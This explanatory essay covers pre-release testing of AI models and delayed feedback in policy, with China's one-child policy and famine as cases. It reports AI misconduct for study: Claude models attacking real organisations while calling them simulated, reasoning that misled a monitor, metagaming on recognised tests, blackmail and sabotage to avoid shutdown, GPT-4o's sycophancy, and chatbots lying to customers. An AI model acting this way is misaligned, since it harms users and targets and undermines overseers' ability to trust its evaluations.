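| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the three releases, half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The forecast of a threefold increase in lying about tools would have been especially useful, since that increase happened.

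#### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's existing tests reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with deployment simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the existing tests did in 7 (54%).

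Some details make that gap a little less impressive. Three of the existing tests' six misses were in one category, extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the tests predicted no change. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less, deployment simulation was right 8 times and the existing tests 9 times. Most of the 13 large changes came from the retrospective forecasts. But large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, and deployment simulation was right about all four of GPT-5.4's, while the existing tests were right about two.

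Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with the harder-to-beat assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Before seeing the outcomes, they preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would do better. The results didn't support it. The forecasts scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the forecasts would occur about 66% of the time.

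One reason is that many of the rates hardly changed. The forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simple assumption that rates will stay the same also can never predict an increase, and its average score doesn't reflect this weakness.

The forecasts in the table weren't available when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and froze new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so hindsight couldn't influence them. Only the first forecasts could have informed the release, and they didn't clearly beat either the simple assumption or the existing tests.

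The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about 3.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to the replay setup, which ran the model slightly differently from ChatGPT. They showed this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and inputs then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the setup. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect setup.

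Williams and colleagues found that their audit for new misbehaviour would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release. This is limited evidence that the audit would catch other new kinds of misalignment, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new kind they knew of in these ChatGPT releases.

#### Agents and outside testers

Replaying an agent's work is much harder than replaying a chat, because an agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. In a trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. It gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and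 read-only access to some services.

Williams and colleagues then showed a judge model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, which is about what guessing would give. However, they had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better.

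Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues substituted WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to be useful to an independent auditor, at least for chat.

### Why ordinary use reveals little about rare catastrophes

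OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. An entirely new kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be noticed reliably. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed that they would reliably notice a new problem if it appeared at least ten times. A problem with a true rate of 0.003%, or about 1 in 35,000, would appear about 20 times on average and very rarely fewer than ten, so they could be fairly confident of noticing problems at least that common, but not rarer ones.

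Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. In a replay of 1 million, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. In a billion conversations with users, the failure would happen about 100 times. In general, if a tester sees no failures in n random conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So even if a test of a million conversations finds no failures, there could still be about 3,000 in a billion.

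This hardly matters for misbehaviour like asking for needless confirmation, whose harm depends on how often it happens, but a catastrophic act could do unacceptable harm even if it happened only once.

Replaying more conversations would help only up to a point. The old conversations were with a less capable model, and users had no reason to ask it for things it couldn't do, so their messages may never prompt a new model to use a dangerous new ability. OpenAI's method also tests one reply at a time, while serious harm may take many steps.

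It is more efficient to test dangerous situations much more often than they occur and then correct for this. Suppose such situations make up 1 in 100,000 conversations, and the model misbehaves in 10% of them. A random sample of a million conversations would contain one failure on average, while a tester who collected 1,000 of the dangerous situations would see about 100. But the tester has to know what the dangerous situations look like and, to estimate the overall rate, how often they arise. OpenAI therefore recommends using deployment simulation alongside stress tests and deliberate attacks on the model, which remain necessary for rare and severe risks.

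### When a model recognises a test

Stress tests are hard to make realistic because dangerous situations often look like tests. A sudden chance to blackmail someone, for example, is evidence that a model is being tested, since real users rarely give it that chance.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They checked how often the model wrote in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested. They also counted instances of metagaming, their term for reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model. Their evaluations included tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' wishes, and for reward hacking.

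| | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Replayed conversations were nearly as hard for the model to identify as real ones were, but it usually recognised the other tests from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

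A monitoring model rated how much metagaming had influenced the tested model's decisions on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 51 in the tests for scheming, 73 in those for reward hacking and less than 0.1 in real conversations. These ratings suggest that awareness of being tested often affected the results, but they don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the test. To learn that, researchers would need to run the same test with and without the clues that it is a test.

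Counting how often models mention being tested can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, mentioned being in a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to the newer model refusing more requests and wording its refusals differently, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests.

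A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to look for this. They train one model to turn another's internal activity into a written description, and a third to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. During Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases where the model seemed to believe it was in a test but didn't say so, and other methods supported this. Counting only the times a model says it is being tested therefore probably understates how often it recognises a test.

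The gap may be growing. Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So when a newer model doesn't mention being tested, that is weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed.

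### Models that treated the real internet as a simulation

Some of Anthropic's models behaved worse when they mistook real systems for part of a test, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published an assessment of what had gone wrong.

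The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The models were told in the instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The seven runs involved four models and each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

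In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often described the internet as simulated in their reasoning. In September it said that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they had written. Anthropic had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence the model saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the setting was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

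Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning because it interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic also found the model reckless, meaning that it tended to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it stopped in only about one in twenty reruns from that point.

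#### Why earlier tests gave no warning

When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. By September it had acknowledged that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested the model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

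The tests had also failed to show clearly which of two versions of Mythos 5 was better aligned. Anthropic had trained one with exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, but now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

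After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with similar features. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but assumed that the people it met were bots or actors.

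This time the models were right that the setting was simulated, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. A well-aligned model might reasonably do things in an obvious simulation that it would never do in the real world. The automated auditor was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the 82% figure doesn't predict behaviour in real use. But models can't always tell whether a setting is real, and Anthropic considers it worrying in itself that they treat a simulation as permission for aggressive acts.

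The incidents also show that a failure can be very rare overall but very likely under certain conditions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and internal use, and found no incidents as severe as the four already known. Those four involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including one of these runs, while a test that recreated the conditions of the incidents could have exposed the problem after a few runs.

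Even when a test or monitor captures the relevant behaviour, the grader may misjudge it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor the actions and their results, it flagged about half. OpenAI's graders also read the model's reasoning when they look for misaligned acts in replayed conversations, so biased reasoning could make OpenAI's forecasts of such acts too low.

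In a later system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

### Training that improves only the score

Anthropic has added versions of these incidents to its standard tests. It could also train models on very similar cases until they pass. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows why good scores after such training might not mean much.

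In some fictional scenarios, Claude models had sabotaged research or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. To study this problem, Kutasov and colleagues wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1%.

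However, training on cases like the test didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Suppose a model misbehaves in ten kinds of situation and the test covers four of them. If training fixes only those four, the model gets a perfect score but still misbehaves in the other six.

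Something like this may have happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those scenarios. The two models differed in other ways too, so we can't identify the cause from this comparison alone.

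The most successful alternative used examples in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer, whereas the test puts the AI itself in the dilemma and lets it act. Training on these examples worked as well on the test as training on the larger set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and gave better results on a broader assessment. The results depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

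A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the training didn't resemble the test. But Bowman's concern about selection pressure still applies if developers use the score to choose among many versions of the training, as Kutasov and colleagues did. The broader assessment makes this less worrying, though it too covered a limited set of failures. The researchers did most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and don't know how well the methods will work on more capable ones.

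Models trained on the same examples of good behaviour can also learn different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this by giving models different documents about their intended values before identical alignment training. A test that stays close to the training examples might not reveal the difference.

Anthropic hopes that interpretability, or looking inside its models, will help with this. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the company increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how its training will shape the alignment of future models.

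Some evidence suggests broader improvement. When Anthropic tested its models for biased reasoning after the security incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed less of it than earlier models. The company hadn't tracked this closely before, so it couldn't have chosen models by their scores on the new test. Anthropic also found that a version of Mythos 5 given more varied alignment exercises showed less biased reasoning. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations and don't show that the models would behave well in every real situation.

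### What to report with a test result

Testers can't remove all these sources of error, but they can give readers enough information to judge how serious they are. Along with a result, they should report:

- Where the inputs came from, when people wrote them, and which uses they leave out. OpenAI's replayed chats, for example, excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.
- How many inputs the test used, and the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out. For no failures in a million random conversations, that is about 3 per million.
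- For a stress test, how often the tested situation is likely to arise in real use, or a plain statement that nobody knows.
- How often the model could tell the test from real use, how the tester measured this, and whether the model behaved better or worse when it noticed.
- Whether the model trained on similar cases, and how many versions the developers tested before choosing this one.
- The result of at least one test that the developers used neither for training nor for choosing between versions.
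- How the grader performed when people checked its work, and whether its verdicts changed when it couldn't read the model's reasoning.
- What the developers forecast before release and what happened afterwards, alongside the forecast they would have made by assuming that nothing would change.

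## Waiting for effects that appear late

Even a test that closely matches real use can reveal only the effects that appear before it ends. Some effects take years to appear, and by then the people in charge have usually made many more decisions. Evidence about a decision that arrives this late is called delayed feedback.

If an effect takes D months to show and a developer releases a new version every T months, about D/T further versions go out before the first version's effect appears. If the effect takes 18 months and releases come every two months, that is nine versions, all of which may share the fault. Many users will have used several versions, so it may be hard to tell which one caused the harm. If the number of users doubles every six months, eight times as many people will be using the product by then.

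Delay is a different problem from noise or falsification. A larger sample helps when feedback varies by chance, and an independent check helps when somebody has altered it, but neither can reveal an effect that hasn't happened yet. For example, a ministry that surveyed a million children and checked every answer still couldn't find out how those children would be living at 40.

### The one-child policy

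In 1980 China began to limit most married couples to one child because its leaders feared that rapid population growth would keep the country poor. Local officials enforced the limit with fines and sometimes with forced abortions and sterilisations. *The Experiment of Eight Million People* (Riley, 2017) explains that the one-child policy was less uniform than its name suggests. Ethnic minorities were exempt in the early years, and from the mid-1980s many rural couples could have a second child if their first was a girl.

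The coercion was obvious immediately, and popular resistance led the government to loosen the rules in 1984. Other costs came much later, because people take decades to grow up and grow old. For a single birth that the policy prevented in 1980, the effects arrive roughly as follows:

| Effect | When it begins |
|---|---|
| One fewer baby in the birth figures | 1980 |
| One fewer person of working age, which in Chinese statistics starts at 16 | 1996 |
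| One fewer potential parent | About 2005 |
| One fewer child to support a parent who was 25 in 1980 and has turned 60 | 2015 |

China's government works in five-year plans, so about seven plans would begin before the last of these effects did.

Even the early birth figures were a poor guide to what the policy had achieved. *Too early or too late* (Qin and Wang, 2017) shows that the average county birth rate in Shanxi, a northern province, had already fallen from 29.7 per 1,000 people in 1972 to 15.9 in 1978.

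The share of Chinese people aged 60 and over passed 20% in 2023, according to Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern era low in 2025* (2026), and had reached 23%, or 323 million people, by the end of 2025. The government has allowed all couples to have two children since January 2016, yet births fell from 14.7 million in 2019 to 7.9 million in 2025, as BOFIT's *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) reports. Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) attributes this partly to the one-child policy, which left a shrinking number of potential mothers. Repealing the policy couldn't reverse that effect, because the missing women would have been born in the 1990s.

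Demographers disagree about how much of the decline the policy caused. China's family planning commission claimed in 2006 that birth control programmes had prevented 400 million births. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) traced the claim to a study that assumed the birth rate would otherwise have continued its 1950–1970 trend in a straight line. It also pointed out that fertility fell similarly in Thailand, which used no coercion. The paper was a reply to Daniel Goodkind, who had calculated that the one-child programme did reduce the population by 400 million by 2015. Such disputes are hard to settle because China's economy and society also changed enormously over those decades.

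The sex ratio at birth was a much earlier warning. Normally about 103 to 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. In China the figure began to rise soon after the one-child policy started, and it rose faster from the mid-1980s, when ultrasound made it easier for couples to abort girls. By 2006 it was almost 117. In some places that allowed a second child only if the first was a girl, it was close to 150 for second births.

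Riley cites estimates that China has about 25 million excess men and that by 2050 more than 40 million men will be unable to find a wife. Officials held a conference on the problem in 1992, when most of the missing girls would still have been children or not yet born. They also banned using ultrasound to learn a baby's sex, but the ratio of boys to girls at birth kept rising. The government had this evidence early enough to reconsider the one-child policy, but kept it.

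### Yicheng's two-child pilot

Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a Communist Party school in Shanxi, warned a national conference about the ageing problem in 1979, before the policy began, and proposed letting couples have two children, according to Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*. As a farmer's son, he also expected rural people to resist a limit of one. After he wrote to several senior leaders, a trial of his plan began in July 1985 in Yicheng, a mostly rural county in Shanxi with about 250,000 people.

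Rural couples there could have two children if they married late and waited between births. The man had to be at least 25 at marriage and the woman 23, both three years above the national minimum. She could have her first child from age 24 and her second from 30. The couple needed a permit for the second child, and one partner had to be sterilised afterwards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese county reins in birth-rate* describes a fine of 1,200 yuan, about a fifth of an average couple's income, for each year a second child came early. Most urban couples and state employees could still have only one child.

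Yicheng's birth rate fell from 11.3 per 1,000 people in 1985 to 8.8 in 2006. By then 36% of families had one child, 55% had two and fewer than 4% had more. China Daily's *Two-child study quells fears of a baby boom* (2013) reports that Yicheng's population grew by 22.8% between 1982 and 2010, while China's grew by 29.8% and Shanxi's by 41.2%. Yicheng's sex ratio at birth was still normal in 2006.

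These results overstate the pilot's effect, because Yicheng was unusual. Liang Zhongtang chose it partly because local people supported the idea. The county's birth rate in 1984 was 11.0, against an average of 14.4 in the province's other counties. Its sex ratio at birth was already normal in 1981, so the pilot may at most have helped to keep it normal.

Qin and Wang tried to separate the effect of the policy from these advantages. They built an artificial comparison county, a weighted mix of five places in Shanxi whose combined birth rate had closely followed Yicheng's from 1972 to 1984. If the birth rates diverged after that, the two-child policy was the likely reason. They found no clear difference up to 1990, but Yicheng had 2.35 more births per 1,000 people than the comparison county in 2000 and 1.97 more in 2010. The true effect may be smaller, because the comparison county was much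 more urban than Yicheng.

Qin and Wang call this a limited effect, and it is far below one forecast that a national two-child policy would add about 18 births per 1,000 people a year. But two births per 1,000 would still be more than a fifth of Yicheng's 2006 birth rate, so Liang Zhongtang's own view that the experiment had no significant effect on the population seems too strong.

Feedback from the pilot itself was delayed. A woman who followed the rules and had her first child at 24 in 1985 couldn't have a second until 1991. Many people ignored the timing, and more than half of the second births in the first decade broke the rules. Even so, officials who judged the pilot after two or three years couldn't have seen its full effect on births.

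### Why the result changed nothing for thirty years

In March 1988 Peng Peiyun, the new head of the family planning commission, told China's leaders that pilots like Yicheng's could produce good results and asked whether to expand them. She later recounted that the leaders refused because they had no assurance that population growth would stay under control, and because they feared people would take an expansion as a sign that everyone would soon be free to have two children.

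The leaders had some reason to be cautious. Births were rising as a large generation reached childbearing age, and the government wanted to keep the population within 1.2 billion until 2000. It compromised by letting rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl, even though officials had warned that this could encourage discrimination against girls.

In May 1988 the commission ended 32 two-child pilots and kept 13. That decision is harder to defend than the refusal to expand the pilots. If the leaders doubted the early results, they had good reason to keep more pilots running to see whether the results would last. Zhao Ziyang, the party's leader, still supported the two-child plan, and one of Riley's interviewees recalled that a meeting to study the results was planned for November 1989 in Yicheng. Zhao lost power after the Tiananmen protests that June, and the meeting never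 happened.

By the early 2000s the evidence was much stronger. The 2000 census and other surveys showed that fertility had fallen well below the level needed to keep the population stable. According to Wang and colleagues, the commission rejected these figures, including those from its own surveys, and warned that births might rebound. In 2004 a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers unsuccessfully proposed phasing the policy out. Riley concludes that the commission wanted to protect its authority and could do so partly because it controlled much of the data that reached the country's leaders. From about 2000, therefore, the delay came mainly from the government's slow response rather than from a lack of evidence.

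The policy's creators expected it to last 30 years, but it lasted 35. In 2013 the government merged the commission with the health ministry and let couples have two children if either partner was an only child. Fewer than 15% of eligible couples applied for a permit, which fitted what researchers had seen in Yicheng. The government announced a general two-child policy in October 2015. *The end of China's one-child policy, 10 years later* (2026), an opinion article in Free Malaysia Today, argues that the consequences of the old policy "have barely begun to materialise".

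### Grain targets based on old harvests

A delay can be deadly even if it doesn't last decades. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rural communes and forced industrialisation, a famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in China from 1959 to 1961. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* that outdated information was one of the famine's main causes.

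Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state had collected its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had enough grain for about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times what people needed to survive. Mass starvation therefore required an uneven distribution of the food. Oddly, they found that during the famine, though not in other years, death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person.

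They attribute this to how the government set grain targets. The government aimed to take everything a region grew beyond what its people needed to live and plant the next crop. It fixed the amount in advance from past harvests. Because measuring a harvest often took more than a year, the targets in practice relied on harvests from two or more years earlier. When production fell in 1959, the government still collected close to what it had planned.

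To see why this hurt fertile regions most, suppose each person needs 250 kilograms of grain a year and every region's harvest is 15% below the forecast.

| Kilograms per person | Fertile region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 300 |
| Amount the state takes | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 340 | 255 |
| Amount left to eat | 190 | 205 |

The fertile region grows more food than the poorer one but is left with less. With up-to-date figures, the state could have taken 90 kilograms from the fertile region and 5 from the poorer one, leaving 250 in each.

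Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the famine deaths. They call the calculation rough, and it relies on reconstructed harvests because the government had exaggerated its production figures. But the pattern also appears in later census counts of how many people born around the famine had survived in each county. Officials at the time of the famine couldn't have falsified those counts.

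False reports and disbelief made the delay worse. Some local leaders overstated their harvests to win promotion, and others understated them to keep grain. Meng and colleagues suggest that the rigid system may have helped the government limit this problem, but it may also have left the government more exposed to delayed feedback. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, but the government didn't cut that year's targets. It began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died.

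### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model passed the company's checks.

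The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The standard evaluations looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new model with those of people using the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the positive results rather than the testers' impressions.

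OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on the company's community forum).

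Supporters of learning from release can fairly count this fast correction in their favour. But OpenAI could act quickly because the flattery was strong enough for people to notice within days. A milder version might have pleased users for months while gradually making their decisions worse, and the ratings would have looked just as good. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, it would release seven or eight more before an effect that took 18 months to appear became visible.

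OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. These changes make a repeat less likely, but sycophancy tests won't detect other problems, and a short trial can't show how a model will affect the volunteers after a year.

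### Rating advice after the outcome is known

Developers could let people see the results of an answer before asking them to rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the details of three products, and the customer had to ask it about them.

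The researchers scored what the customer really gained. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable one was $400 scored 0.8.

They first trained a chatbot in the usual way, on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. During training, its ratings rose while the customers' real gains fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution.

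In the alternative, called hindsight simulation, another AI model predicted what would happen after the customer's choice, and the simulated customer gave a rating only after learning the result. Exaggerating didn't improve the chatbot's ratings, because its claims had no influence on the simulated outcome. With this method, ratings and real gains rose together.

Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. Each person used one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

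| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real gain | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a short comparison test like OpenAI's would have shown no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

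The method works well when people can say in advance which outcome matters and can simulate it, as they can with the features of a television. It is much less clear how anyone would simulate the effect of two years of daily conversation on a person's friendships or judgement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events will need more than this method. They also used fairly small models and prepared replies, so their results don't show how well it would work for a large commercial assistant.

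To learn about slow effects on users, researchers have to follow real people. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised controlled study of the psychological and social effects of chatbot use. Random assignment matters because lonely people may be more inclined to talk to chatbots, which could make chatbots look like the cause of their loneliness. But even a well-designed study can only detect effects that appear while it lasts, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results come out.

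### Remedies and how they fail

An **early indicator** is something people can measure soon that predicts a later effect. The sex ratio at birth is a good one, because a shortage of baby girls will almost certainly become a shortage of women. A user's approval is a weaker one, and training on it can destroy its predictive value. Liang and colleagues found that higher first ratings went with higher real gains among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but found no significant link among those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. This is another reason to keep some measures out of training.

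People can also calculate a late effect instead of waiting for it, as Liang Zhongtang did when he warned about ageing. But the calculation will be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. Song Jian, a missile scientist whose work helped justify the one-child policy, assumed that women would go on having three children each for a century, and projected that China could have 4.3 billion people by 2080.

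A developer could keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on one version of a model for 18 months before giving it to everyone. This would reveal effects that a two-week test misses, but if development continued at the usual pace, the findings would concern a model nine versions out of date. They would still be useful if later versions affected people in the same way, but the trial couldn't show whether they did. The developer could instead compare people who received every update with a group that stayed on the original version. That would measure the combined effect of the updates, but not show which one was responsible. Decision-makers may also ignore a long trial, as the Chinese government did for most of the thirty years it ran one in Yicheng.

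**Slower release.** If an effect takes 18 months to appear, a developer that releases a version every two months will release nine more before seeing it. Releasing every six months would reduce that to three. However, if the developer packed the same improvements into fewer releases, each release would be three times as large and its effects would be harder to trace to a cause.

Developers that slow down new releases must still make corrections quickly. A developer that allowed changes only twice a year would have left the flattering version of GPT-4o in place for months. China's grain planners changed their targets too slowly, and people starved while the government worked from old harvest figures.

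## Widening a trial in steps

Once a trial has gone well, somebody has to decide how fast to extend it, which means choosing how large the next step should be and how long to pause before taking another.

Suppose an agency has tried a policy on 1% of the population and wants to reach everyone. It needs two more steps if it multiplies coverage by ten each time, or seven if it doubles coverage. If the policy has a fault that appears only when it covers more than 30% of people, an agency that doubles coverage will run into the fault at 32%, while one that multiplies by ten will go straight from 10% to 100% and run into it when everyone is covered.

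Small steps help much less if the pauses between them are too short. If the fault takes five months to become visible and the agency doubles coverage every three months, coverage will reach 64% before the agency learns of the fault. Two doublings with no feedback between them amount to one fourfold step. With six-month pauses, coverage would still be at 32% when the agency found the fault, but a policy with no fault would take three and a half years to reach everyone instead of 21 months.

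Faults of this kind are common because scale changes the conditions. A county that switches to growing melons can sell them at the usual price, but if every county does the same, the price collapses. A new tax break may bring in firms from neighbouring counties, but not once those counties offer it too. A ministry can send its best people to 19 sites but not to 2,000 counties, which may be one reason the growth effects of China's pilots shrank by 74% on roll-out. Wider use also turns up problems too rare to appear in a small trial.

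### Household farming, 1978 to 1983

On China's collective farms, production teams of a few dozen households worked the land together and divided the income by work points, which rewarded attendance more than results. In late 1978, after a severe drought, 18 households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide their team's land. Each would deliver its share of the grain owed to the state and the collective, and keep the rest. Xiaogang reportedly harvested about 66 tonnes of grain in 1979, up from 18 tonnes in 1978. Part of the gain must have come from better weather, but other villages in Anhui that tried similar arrangements also did well. The province's leader, Wan Li, protected them.

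Beijing gave way in stages. At the end of 1978 the party's draft rules on agriculture still prohibited household contracts. In September 1979 it made an exception for isolated households in remote mountain areas, and a year later for poor regions where people had lost faith in the collective. Around the start of 1982 it accepted household farming as legitimate anywhere. The share of teams that had switched rose as follows:

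| Year | Share farming by household | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1% | 1 |
| 1980 | 14% | 13 |
| 1981 | 45% | 31 |
| 1982 | 80% | 35 |
| 1983 | 98% | 18 |

These were large steps, but none added much more than a third of the countryside, and a harvest came between each step and the next. Farmers and officials had seen three harvests before most teams switched.

Household farming began in poor places, unlike most of the official pilots that came later. Hungry villages had the least to lose, so a failure there would have been easier to justify. But success in the hills of Anhui did not prove that the system would suit the large mechanised farms of the north-east. Heilongjiang province, which had many of these farms, was among the last to switch.

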